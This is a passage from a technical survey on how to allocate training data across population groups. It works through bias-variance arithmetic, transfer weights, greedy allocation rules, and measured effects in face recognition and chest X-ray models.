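| Samples from B | Error if D = 0.1 | Error if D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 25 | 0.0084 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| 1,000 | 0.0092 | 0.0340 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |

Adding 100 samples from B cuts the error by a quarter if D = 0.1 and raises it by half if D = 0.2. Even at D = 0.2, the first 25 samples help slightly.

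To find the best amount, let w be B's share of the data. The total is then n_A/(1 − w), and the error becomes

(σ²/n_A)(1 − w) + w² D².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = σ² / (2 n_A D²),

capped at 1. Pooling does more harm than good once B's share exceeds twice this value. At the best share, the error is lower than it would be without B by a fraction w/2. The best share is inversely proportional to n_A, so outside data matters less as A's own data grows. The next table uses σ² = 1 and D = 0.1.

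| Samples from A | Best share from B | Best number from B | Error without B | Lowest error with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | no limit | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| 200 | 25% | 67 | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |
| 400 | 12.5% | 57 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |

The best number from B approaches 50, or σ²/(2D²), and does not fall to zero. But those samples make less and less difference.

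Pooling also changes the return on A's own data. With 100 samples from each group, one more sample from A lowers the error by about 0.00005 if D = 0.1 and 0.000125 if D = 0.2, compared with 0.0001 without B. Data from B therefore halves the return on A's data at D = 0.1 and raises it by 25% at D = 0.2. If the groups had the same mean, the return would fall to a quarter of its value without B, as the effective-sample formula predicts when the sample doubles and error falls as 1/n. The return is higher when the means differ because A's samples also dilute the bias, and this effect is larger at D = 0.2.

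The same pattern appears in classification. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, analyse a model that separates two classes with a cutoff halfway between their averages. In the outside data, both classes are shifted by the same distance. With 100 samples from the group of interest and a moderate shift, the error was lowest with 28 outside samples and rose as more were added. They also found that error fell and then rose in some image classifiers.

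A team that knows which samples come from B can avoid the harm by giving them less weight. In the example with D = 0.2 and 100 samples from each group, the best estimate gives B's average a weight of 1/6 and A's a weight of 5/6. Its error is 0.0083, compared with 0.0150 for simple pooling and 0.0100 for A alone. With the right weight, data from B never raises the error in this example, however large D is. De Silva and colleagues got similar results with neural networks, but they had to know which samples came from outside the group of interest and needed separate data from that group to tune the weight.

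Choosing the weight is hard when A has little data, which is when outside data is most useful. With 100 samples from A, any estimate of D has a standard error of at least 0.1, so the team cannot reliably tell D = 0.1 from D = 0.2. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) describes a rule for the similar problem of adding observational data to a randomised trial. Under this rule, researchers pool the two if they are sure the bias is smaller than about σ/√n, where n is the size of the trial, and otherwise use the trial alone. Without prior knowledge that the bias is small, no method can make the confidence interval much narrower and still guarantee its coverage.

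### Why harm occurs and how to remove it

Rolf, Packer and colleagues distinguish two causes of harm, each illustrated with a straight-line model.

**The model is too limited to fit both groups.** In their example, the outcome falls by 1 for each unit of the feature in both groups, but the intercept is −10 in A and 10 in B. The feature averages 10 in A and −10 in B. Fitting one line to equal amounts of data from both groups gives a slope almost twice as steep as the true one, because the line has to pass near both clusters. The model does worse on A as more data comes from B.

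Giving each group its own intercept fixes this problem. The model then has the same form as the earlier shared linear model, in which data from B helps estimate the slope and does no harm. Reweighting would be a poor substitute, because adjusting a single line to fit A better makes it fit B worse.

**One group's data is noisier.** In the other example, the same line is correct for both groups, but B's outcomes are much noisier and its feature varies less. Ordinary fitting treats each sample as equally reliable, so a moderate amount of data from B makes the model worse on A. With enough data from B, the noise averages out and the model improves.

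The arithmetic is easier for an average. Suppose both groups have the same mean, but the variance is 1 in A and 10 in B, and the team has n_A = 100 samples from A and n_B from B. The simple average has an error of (n_A + 10 n_B)/(n_A + n_B)². The best weighted average gives each sample from B a tenth the weight of a sample from A, and its error is 1/(n_A + n_B/10).

| Samples from B | Error, equal weights | Error, best weights |
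|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0275 | 0.0091 |
| 800 | 0.0100 | 0.0056 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

With noise, simple pooling does harm at first and helps only after 800 samples, whereas with a difference in means, the first samples help and later ones do harm. A team that tests only one amount of outside data could therefore draw the wrong conclusion in either case.

Reweighting is the right remedy for noise, and after it the effective-sample formula applies with a transfer weight of 0.1. Training a separate model for A would also remove the harm, but it would lose the tenfold reduction in error that a large dataset from B can provide. Extra intercepts would not help, because the groups already share the correct intercept.

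*When More is Less* (2023) argues that combining sources can also create a misleading pattern that neither source contains alone. Suppose one hospital has mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones. A model trained on both can learn to recognise the hospital from marks on the image and use that as a sign of disease. A new intercept or a correction for noise would not necessarily prevent this.

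### A general bound

The bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) extends the trade-off between noise and bias to models that give yes-or-no answers. The team trains a model to minimise a weighted error, with weight 1 − w on the average error in A's training data and w on the average error in B's. Apart from a small correction for sampling, the model's error on A is, with high probability, at most

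R_A* + C √((1 − w)²/n_A + w²/n_B) + 2w (H/2 + λ).

R_A* is the lowest error on A that any model of the chosen type could achieve. The square-root term is the cost of having limited data, and C is larger for more flexible types of model. The last term is the cost of relying on a different group, and it has two parts:

- **H measures how different the inputs are.** It is large if two models of the chosen type can disagree much more often on one group's inputs than on the other's. The team can approximate it without labels by training a model to tell which group an input came from.
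- **λ measures whether one model can serve both groups.** It is the lowest total error that a single model of the chosen type can achieve on A and B together. In the example with two intercepts, no single line fits both groups, so the equivalent of λ would be large.

If every sample has equal weight, w = n_B/(n_A + n_B) and the square root reduces to 1/√(n_A + n_B). More data from B lowers the second term of the bound and raises the third, just as it lowers the variance and raises the bias of a pooled average.

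The bound also implies a point beyond which outside data is useless. Suppose B's data is unlimited. Moving a weight of w from A to B lowers the second term by wC/√n_A and raises the third by 2w(H/2 + λ). The move lowers the bound only if

n_A < (C / (H + 2λ))².

Ben-David and colleagues put this threshold at about 3,130 samples, using values chosen to resemble those of a model that classifies product reviews. With more samples than that from A, the bound is lowest when the team ignores B's data completely, however much of it there is.

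That threshold comes from the form of the bound and may not apply to the actual error. The bound adds the bias itself, so its bias term grows in proportion to the weight on B, even when that weight is tiny. In the example of the average, the bias is squared, so a small enough weight on B adds almost no error from bias and always lowers the total error. De Silva and colleagues found the same in their experiments, where the best weight on the group's own data was close to 1 but never exactly 1. They also calculated the bound for their cutoff model and found that it was far above the true error and did not show the dip.

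The bound can still guide the choice of weights. When Ben-David and colleagues trained models on reviews of different products, the error varied with w in much the same way as an approximation to the bound, and the weight that minimised the approximation gave a low error. But they warn that the datasets were much too small for the bound's numerical values to be meaningful.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) apply similar reasoning to hospitals that add data one source at a time. They prove that adding a source moves the training data farther from the test population if the source is sufficiently farther from that population than the enlarged training set is. This greater distance raises an upper limit on the error, but the error itself may still fall because the dataset is larger.

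Distance can also be a misleading measure of how useful the data is. In another cutoff example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, A's inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and B's from 0 to 2, and the correct cutoff is 0.5 in both. Half of B's samples fall in A's range, so two samples from B are worth about one from A, and enough samples from B can bring the error as close to zero as the team likes. Yet the distance between the groups is 1/4 by a standard measure, and error bounds that add this distance never fall below 1/4. A large distance between two groups is therefore not enough reason to discard one group's data.

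## How cross-group effects break the allocation rules

A rule based only on what each group gains from its own data can produce the wrong allocation when the team trains one shared model. Data bought from one country then raises performance in several, and the best allocation may include no data from some countries.

### Two groups that help each other

Suppose group A makes up 20% of the population and group B makes up 80%. Samples cost the same, and a sample from either group is worth t samples from the other. The effective sample sizes are

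m_A = n_A + t n_B and m_B = n_B + t n_A.

Above the floor, each group's error is 1/m, a power law with p = 1, and the team wants the lowest population error. Replacing one sample from B with one from A raises m_A by 1 − t and lowers m_B by the same amount. At the best allocation such a swap changes nothing, so 0.2/m_A² = 0.8/m_B², which means that m_B = 2m_A. This is the earlier rule for separate groups, applied to effective sample sizes. Since m_A and m_B add up to (1 + t)n, A's best share of the data is

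α_A = (1 − 2t) / (3(1 − t)).

Group A's share is 33% without transfer, 19% at t = 0.3 and zero from t = 0.5. Even if all the data comes from B, A's effective sample is t times as large as B's. The 33% share makes A's sample half the size of B's, so once t reaches 0.5, A's effective sample is at least that large relative to B's without any data from A.

The threshold at which A's share reaches zero depends on the curve. If the marginal return falls as m^(−s), the best m_B is r = 4^(1/s) times m_A, and the threshold is t = 1/r.

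| Curve | A's best share at t = 0 | A's best share at t = 0.1 | Share reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 5.9% | 0% | t = 0.06 |
| Logarithmic utility | 20% | 13% | t = 0.25 |
| Power-law error, p = 0.1 | 22% | 16% | t = 0.28 |
| Power-law error, p = 0.5 | 28% | 24% | t = 0.40 |
| Power-law error, p = 1 | 33% | 30% | t = 0.50 |

Proportional sampling was exactly right for logarithmic curves without transfer. With even a little transfer, it buys too much from the smaller group.

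Ignoring transfer often raises the population error only slightly. With p = 1 and t = 0.5, a team that ignores transfer and takes 33% of its data from A has a population error only 5% above the lowest possible, and A's own error is a quarter lower than if the team had taken no data from A. Overestimating transfer raises the population error more. If the team assumes t = 0.5 and takes data only from B, but t is really 0.1, the population error is 71% above the lowest possible.

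Transfer has the opposite effect when a team wants equal errors. Suppose A is harder to learn, so its error is 2/m_A while B's is still 1/m_B. Equal errors require m_A = 2m_B, so A's share must be (2 − t) / (3(1 − t)).

| Transfer weight | A's share for the lowest population error | A's share for equal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 100% |

The two aims call for increasingly different datasets because every sample now helps both groups. To make one group's effective sample twice as large as the other's, the team needs a more uneven allocation as t grows, and above t = 0.5 no allocation can do it. However, equalizing the groups' errors raises the population error by the same proportion in all three rows, to 29% above the lowest possible.

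### Four countries with different prices

Cai and colleagues' hypothetical deforestation model adds prices. An image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 in the other countries, and the budget is 1,000. Country 4 has half the area of each of the others. As before, performance is the square root of the effective sample size, images from another country have a weight of 0.3, and country 2's own images have a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.

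| Strategy | Images from countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Performance in countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Proportional to area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7, 16.7, 19.7, 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Worst-group-first | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Best plan if transfer were zero | 333, 167, 83, 333 | 22.5, 17.6, 18.3, 22.5 | 20.2 |
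| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Priority of 1.5 for country 4 | 143, 0, 0, 857 | 20.0, 17.3, 17.3, 30.0 | 21.2 |

The zero-transfer plan follows from the general rule. With square-root curves, the number of images from a country is proportional to its own-data weight divided by the square of its price, which gives the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.25 : 1. Accounting for prices is enough for this plan to achieve more than half of the possible improvement over equal sampling.

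When transfer is included, the best plan is to buy no images in countries 2 and 3. At that allocation, one more unit of money would raise the sum of the four performances by 0.043 if spent in country 1 or 4, by 0.035 in country 2 and by 0.025 in country 3. Country 2 still does better than under equal sampling, because a thousand images from elsewhere are worth 300 standard images to it, whereas equal sampling gives it an effective sample of 280.

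Worst-group-first sampling does nearly the reverse. It spends almost half the budget in country 2, whose images are the least informative, and reaches the same average as equal sampling. This is the best possible plan for a team that cares only about the lowest group performance.

The plan with the highest average buys no data from countries 2 and 3, and it depends on a transfer weight that the team has to estimate. If the true weight were 0.1, performance in those two countries would be 10.0 under this plan instead of 17.3. The plan for zero transfer would give them 12.6 and 12.9. The average would still be slightly higher under the first plan, at 16.7 against 16.3, because countries 1 and 4 gain so much. A team that measures only the average could therefore miss the error in its estimate, so it needs test images from countries where it buys no training data.

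A pilot sample could reveal the weights, but it also uses part of the budget. Buying 100 images in each country takes half the budget and lowers the highest average the team can reach from 21.4 to 20.2. Buying 20 images in each country lowers it only to 21.2.

Control engineers face a similar conflict between using an estimate and improving it. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explains that a controller that always acts on its current estimate may never produce the variation needed to correct that estimate, so engineers sometimes add small disturbances. Buying a few images from countries 2 and 3 would serve the same purpose, since the team otherwise never learns how useful those images are.

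### Why the greedy rule often works anyway

The theorem that guarantees the greedy rule does not apply to these four countries, because transfer changes how much each country gains from its own data. Yet Cai and colleagues found that the rule reached the best utility both with equal priorities and with extra priority for country 4. With equal priorities and batches of 100, the rule alternates between countries 1 and 4.

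They then tried problems with two to ten groups, drawing prices, priorities and transfer weights at random between 0 and 1. For the curve, they used the logarithm or the square root of the effective sample size. The difference between the greedy solution and the one from standard optimisation approached zero as the batches became smaller. They left a mathematical explanation to future work.

One explanation is that doubling the data from every group doubles every effective sample size, which lowers every marginal return by the same fraction. The ranking of the groups by return on money therefore depends only on the share of money the team has spent on each group so far. For the same reason, the best division is the same at every budget.

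Let x_k be the list of spending shares after k equal batches, and let e_i stand for spending everything on group i. If the next batch comes from group i, the shares become

x_(k+1) = x_k + (1/(k+1)) (e_i − x_k).

Each step of the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard algorithm for maximising a concave function, finds the option with the steepest slope and moves part of the way towards it. With these curves, the group with the steepest slope at the money spent so far also has the steepest slope at the full budget. A greedy buyer with small batches therefore takes the same steps as the algorithm would if applied to finding the best division of the full budget.

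Freund and Grigas (2013), in *New Analysis and Results for the Frank-Wolfe Method*, prove that this step size leads to the maximum. After N steps, the result falls short by at most

C (1 + ln N) / (2N),

where C measures how sharply the function curves. Going from 100 to 1,000 batches lowers this limit by a factor of about seven. The greedy rule compares the gains from whole batches instead of slopes, but the bound still holds. With these curves, the batch with the largest gain also produces the best next division of the money, so each greedy step does at least as well as the step in the proof.

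The bound requires C to be finite. Logarithmic and square-root curves are infinitely steep at zero, but with positive transfer weights, every group has a positive effective sample once the team has bought any data. Transfer therefore makes this proof easier. The argument also covers power-law errors if all groups share one exponent, even if their floors and constants differ.

Noise in the estimated returns has a limited effect on the allocation. Freund and Grigas show that if each choice is only approximately the best, the errors do not accumulate, and the final shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the error in a typical choice. An unlucky early batch also matters less as the dataset grows, because it makes up a smaller share of the total.

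The team can also retrain less often by making each batch larger than the last. *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (2025), which describes a software package for these methods, lists a family of step sizes ℓ/(k + ℓ). Equal batches correspond to ℓ = 1, and batches that grow in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on correspond to ℓ = 2. For growing batches, Freund and Grigas's bound has no logarithm, and after 100 batches it is about 30% lower than for equal ones.

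The same mathematics applies when one source supplies data on several groups. In Harding and colleagues' example, a planner estimates average body mass index from two clinics, and each measurement at the urban clinic adds an average of 0.8 of an active person and 0.2 of an inactive one. These fractions act like transfer weights. The error sums one term proportional to 1/n for each group, so the best plan spends about 15% of the money at the urban clinic whatever the budget, and a greedy planner would approach that figure. A clinic's mix of patients is also easier to learn than a transfer weight. Harding and colleagues calculate that if the planner knows the group shares to within a small relative error ε, the plan performs at most about 6ε worse.

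Outside this family of curves, the evidence for following local slopes comes from experiments. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that can be misled by a second attribute, such as the background behind a bird. Their groups are the four combinations of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land. They derived the change in group shares that would raise average accuracy across the groups fastest, and compared it with moving straight towards equal shares. From three unbalanced starting points on each of four datasets, following the slope improved accuracy faster. But they chose starting points where the two directions diverged and their theory predicted a substantial difference, so the usual advantage is probably smaller.

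The study also found that many allocations perform almost equally well. In a simplified model with normally distributed features, equal shares gave an accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the 117,649 allocations on a grid reached at least 91.8%. A team whose allocation is already near the top therefore has little to gain from adjusting it further, and can choose among the best allocations by price.

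### When early purchases become a mistake

The Frank-Wolfe argument assumes that the best division of money is the same at every budget, which is false when groups have different exponents. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on mixtures of text sources and measured perplexity, a score for how poorly the model predicts text. They tuned one mixture for 0.3 billion tokens and another for 1.2 billion.

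| Mixture | Perplexity after 0.3 billion tokens | Perplexity after 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Tuned for 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |

Each mixture did best at its own scale, but by less than 0.5%. Using either one instead of equal shares mattered much more than choosing between them. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the ranking of some text sources reversed when the data increased tenfold.

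A change in the best shares does not by itself make the greedy rule fail. In the earlier example of two separate groups with exponents of 0.5 and 0.25, the first group's best share falls as the budget grows from about 1,500 to 123,000 samples, but its best number of samples rises from about 500 to 23,000. A greedy buyer can follow this path because doing so only requires adding data.

Kang and colleagues prove that when each source contributes its own power-law term, multiplying one group's data by a given factor along such a path always goes with multiplying the other group's data by a fixed factor, wherever on the path the team starts. Here, a 100-fold increase in the second group's data goes with about a 46-fold increase in the first group's. The best allocations at two small budgets therefore determine the best allocation at any larger one.

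The greedy rule gets into trouble when the best number of samples from some group falls as the budget grows, because the team cannot return data it has already bought. Transfer combined with saturation can cause this. Suppose data from both groups costs 1 per unit, the budget is 2, and

M_A = min(30, 30n_A + 21n_B), M_B = 7n_B.

Performance on group A rises steadily and then stops rising at 30. One unit of data from group B improves performance on A as much as 0.7 units from A, and it also improves performance on B. The team wants the highest total performance across the two groups.

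With a budget of 1, buying from A gives 30 and buying from B gives 28 (21 in A and 7 in B), so the greedy rule buys from A. This brings performance in A to its maximum, so a second unit from A would add nothing, while one from B would add 7. The rule therefore buys from B next and ends with 37. The best allocation for a budget of 2 is to buy both units from B, which gives 30 + 14 = 44, because B's data alone is enough to bring A to its maximum.

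Smaller batches do not help. Each small purchase from A adds 30 per unit and each from B adds 28, so the rule keeps buying from A until it has a full unit. Spending the whole budget in one batch would have led to the right choice here, because the rule would have compared 30 with 44.

The sharp corner in the curve exaggerates the greedy rule's loss. If performance in A instead approaches its maximum smoothly, as 30(1 − e^(−2m)) with m = n_A + 0.7n_B, the greedy rule with very small batches gets 39.3, while buying only from B gets 42.2. The loss is then 7% instead of 16%.

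The greedy rule can lose only a limited amount when data never hurts and every batch adds less as the dataset grows. Suppose the budget buys d equally priced batches. Adding all the batches of the best allocation to the team's current data would raise utility to at least the best possible level. Because their gains diminish, at least one of these batches would close at least 1/d of the remaining gap by itself. The greedy rule picks a batch at least as good, so after d purchases at most (1 − 1/d)^d of the original gap remains. This fraction is always below 1/e, or about 37%, so the rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. *Randomized Algorithms for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization on the Integer Lattice* (2021) credits Nemhauser and colleagues with the first proof of this kind of guarantee. For the two purchases in the example, the formula guarantees 75%, or 33 out of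 44.

*Maximizing Monotone Submodular Functions over the Integer Lattice* (2015) describes a faster variant with almost the same guarantee. The variant sets a high threshold, adds any units whose gain exceeds it, and then lowers the threshold. This saves computation when there are many possible batches, but it does not prevent the mistake in the example, because A's data would pass the threshold first.

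If the team has fitted curves for A and B, a better remedy is to work out the best allocation of the whole budget, buy data towards that allocation, and revise the plan as new results come in. This relies on extrapolated curves, while the greedy rule needs only local estimates, so planning makes most sense when one group is clearly approaching its maximum and another group's data also helps it.

### Harmful data and a single model

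All of these allocations use the whole budget. If data from one group can harm performance on another, using the whole budget for a single pooled model may be worse than stopping before it runs out.

Suppose only 100 samples from A exist, but the team can buy as many from B as it wants. Individual values have a variance of 1, the group means differ by 0.2, and the team considers both means equally important to estimate. The table leaves out the random variation between individuals, which no plan can remove.

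| Plan | Error in A | Error in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 from B, one pooled average | 0.0196 | 0.0092 | 0.0144 |
| 1,000 from B, one pooled average | 0.0340 | 0.0012 | 0.0176 |
| 1,000 from B, separate averages | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0055 |
| 1,000 from B, best weights for each group | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 0.0045 |

With one pooled average, the best number from B is about 170. Buying 1,000 raises the average error by 22%. But a team that stops at 170 accepts an average error more than twice as high as it would get from buying 1,000 and estimating the groups separately. The allocation and the model have to be chosen together. (The last row assumes that the team knows how far apart the means are.)

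A greedy buyer that stops when no batch helps would find the 170, but it can stop too early when B's data is merely noisy. In the earlier example, simple pooling improved the estimate for A only after 800 samples from B. A greedy buyer trying to improve that estimate would see the first batch make it worse and stop before reaching 800.

Neural networks can also do better with less data. Pan and colleagues trained a bird classifier on 9,000 images in which species and background were linked, so the model could use the background as a shortcut. Its accuracy averaged 76.6% across the four groups but was only 37.6% on the worst group. When they discarded images to reach the group shares their method recommended, these figures rose to 90.1% and 84.8%. When they instead reached those shares by repeating images from under-represented groups, the figures rose only to 82.1% and 54.1%. Repeating images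 to reach equal shares hardly changed the average and slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group.

When images are discarded to reach equal shares, the paper reports an average accuracy of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the worst group's accuracy cannot be above the average. The other results show that more training images did not make a better model in this case. They also suggest that repeating rare examples, a common way to give them more weight, can be a poor substitute for removing the misleading pattern.

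### Raising the worst-off group

Worst-group-first sampling assumes that a group's own data is the best way to help it. This holds in the four-country example, even for country 3, where a unit of money buys half an image from the country itself or the equivalent of 0.3 images from elsewhere. If images from country 3 cost 4 instead of 2, a unit of money would buy only a quarter of one. Buying from country 1 would then help country 3 more, but the rule would still buy from country 3 whenever that country performed worst.

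With three or more groups, worst-group-first sampling can fail even if each group's own data improves that group's performance most per dollar. Suppose data from A and B do not help the other group, but a sample from group C helps each of them as much as 0.9 of its own samples. Performance on C is already high, and all samples cost the same. Worst-group-first sampling alternates between A and B, so 1,000 samples give each an effective sample size of 500. Collecting all 1,000 samples from C would give each an effective sample size of 900.

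Buying the sample that most helps the current worst group would not solve this problem, because a sample from A still helps A more than a sample from C does. The team has to consider both groups at once. If it knows the transfer weights and all groups have the same curve, it can find the best plan by maximising the smallest effective sample size. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

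### Which rule to use with which effect

The table judges the share formula and the greedy rule by total utility, and worst-group-first sampling by the performance of the worst-off group.

| Cross-group effect | Formula for the best shares | Greedy rule | Worst-group-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level effects only | Holds if all samples cost the same and add equally to the pooled term | Optimal if returns diminish | Can miss cheaper help from another group |
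| Constant positive transfer weights, with the same logarithmic, square-root or power-law curve for all groups | Holds for effective sample sizes, not for the numbers bought | Approaches the optimum as batches shrink | Works for two groups if each group's own data is the best value for it |
| Helpful data, but some groups saturate | Fails | Achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain if returns diminish | Keeps paying for a group that has stopped improving |
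| Harmful data | Fails | Has no guarantee, and can stop too early | Can lower performance in other groups |

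## Measured effects in faces, medical images and text

Researchers have measured how data from other groups affects real models and found that it can help, make little difference or do harm. Most of their experiments measure performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

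### Faces

In *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023) simulated a company that responds to a bias audit by collecting photographs of a group it had left out. They used three photo datasets, each divided into four racial groups.

| Collection | Training people per group | Photographs per person |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 180 | 25 |
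| VMER | 400 | 108 |
| BUPT | 5,000 | 18 |

The researchers trained a network on people from one group, then added more people in steps, from either that group or another, retraining from scratch each time. The task was to tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Nobody in the test photographs appeared in the training data, and each test pair showed people from a single group.

Every addition of data raised the AUC for every group, in all three collections and with all three network designs tested. The group with the lowest initial AUC improved significantly more with its own photographs than with those of any other group. Worst-group-first sampling would therefore have added the data that helped this group most.

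Adding data sometimes widened the gap between groups. In BUPT, adding African faces narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups, because the AUC for African faces had been the lowest. Adding Caucasian faces widened it, even when the initial training set contained none, because the model already did best on them. Every group improved in both cases, so a team that judged only by the gap would have rejected the added Caucasian faces even though they helped every group.

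In the VMER photograph collection, each group's own photographs improved performance on its faces the most. In the BUPT collection, however, African and Caucasian photographs improved performance on Asian and Indian faces more than Asian and Indian photographs did.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues had already seen this in BUPT in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). They trained networks on photographs of 7,000 people from a single group and tested them on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group. The table gives the accuracy of one network, ArcFace, in percent.

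| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

On Asian faces, the network trained on Caucasian photographs scored 4.6 points higher than the one trained on Asian photographs. The transfer weight from Caucasian to Asian faces is therefore above 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. The weights also depend strongly on the direction of transfer. Training on African photographs gave 75.0% on Asian faces, while training on Asian photographs gave 58.6% on African faces, only 8.6 points above chance.

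The cause is probably the photographs rather than the people in them. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that faces fill more of the frame in BUPT's Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for this, but lighting, pose or image quality could also differ between groups. The pattern did not appear in VMER or BFW, so a team should not reuse transfer weights from one collection in another. The group labels are also rough, since BUPT's creators assigned them using nationality and commercial software.

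### A balanced set of faces

Hong and colleagues increased the size of the training set. Gwilliam and colleagues also tried 89 mixes of the four groups, keeping the training set at 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. The table below shows five of these mixes. The last column is the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is lower when the accuracies are closer together.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
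|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

The half-and-half mix did better than the balanced set for all four groups, including the two with no photographs in the training data. The balanced set also didn't give the most even results across groups. Similarly, the best plan in the four-country example bought no images from two of the countries.

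The mix that produced the most even accuracy across groups gave lower accuracy than the balanced set for every group. The gaps narrowed mainly because accuracy fell by 8.6 points on Caucasian faces and 4.8 points on Indian faces.

Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the mix with 30% African faces, which had the same mean accuracy as the balanced set and a much lower variance. Chance may explain much of that difference in variance, because giving about 84 of the 5,000 places to Indian instead of African faces raised the variance from 8.2 to 12.2. The large differences between the more extreme mixes are better evidence.

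These results may also include an exception to the finding that the worst-off group gains most from its own data. When trained only on African faces, the network was least accurate on Asian faces. Adding 2,500 Asian people to a training set of 2,500 African people gave 68.9% accuracy on Asian faces, while adding 2,500 Caucasian people instead gave 72.9%. However, the two studies used different measures. These results are accuracies, which depend on the cutoff for calling two photographs a match. Hong and colleagues used the AUC because the best cutoff shifts as the training data change.

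The value of more data also depends on whether it comes from new people or from people already in the set. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs from one group, either as five more of each person already in the set or as ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of the same people raised accuracy more than adding new people for all but one combination of training and test group. Counting only people or only photographs would miss this difference.

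### Men and women in medical images

In medical images, the balance of men and women in the training data has had a less consistent effect. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used chest X-rays from two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. They built training sets of a fixed size in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women. They trained a separate model for each disease on ten random splits of the data and tested it on equal numbers of men and women.

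The researchers used only one X-ray per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had more than a hundred. They chose one that showed the disease where they could. Software had extracted the labels from hospital records, and the label "no finding" was often wrong.

For most combinations of disease and dataset, models did not do better on whichever sex supplied more of the training images, which suggests that a shortage of images did not cause the gap between the sexes in most cases. In the NIH data, models that looked for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) did better on men even when every training image showed a woman. In CheXpert, models for the same disease did better on women. The balance of the sexes in the training data did affect performance for some diseases, in some cases strongly.

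Weng and colleagues then tested whether breast tissue, which can obscure the lungs, explained the gap. The gap remained after they cropped out the lower two fifths of each image. They also tested the pneumothorax models on the other collection. The large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection had supplied the training data. Changing the allocation of training data is unlikely to remove a gap that comes from the test images or their labels.

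One possible cause is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models in both collections were more likely to classify an X-ray as negative if it showed no drain. They did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, or a drain but no collapsed lung. If one sex has more of these cases in the test data, the model will appear to work less well for that sex.

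Later work, including chest X-ray experiments by Alloula and colleagues in 2025, supports the finding that sex balance in the training data often matters little. Two other comparisons seem to conflict with this, but neither shows what would have happened with a different mix of patients. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the model did better on men in all three collections tested and worse on younger and older patients, in line with each group's share of the training data. The trade publication AuntMinnieEurope describes a pneumonia model that did better on men after training on data that were 57% male. These gaps could have other causes. For example, pneumonia could be harder to see in women's X-rays, or the labels on those X-rays could be less reliable.

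Models that outline organs or tumours are usually scored by how much their outline overlaps the true one, and the same error in the outline reduces the overlap more in a small organ. If a model draws a spherical organ's outline 1 millimetre inside the true edge all the way round, it captures 90% of the volume when the organ's radius is 30 millimetres and 88% when it is 25. Two groups with organs of different sizes can therefore have different scores even if the outlines are equally accurate.

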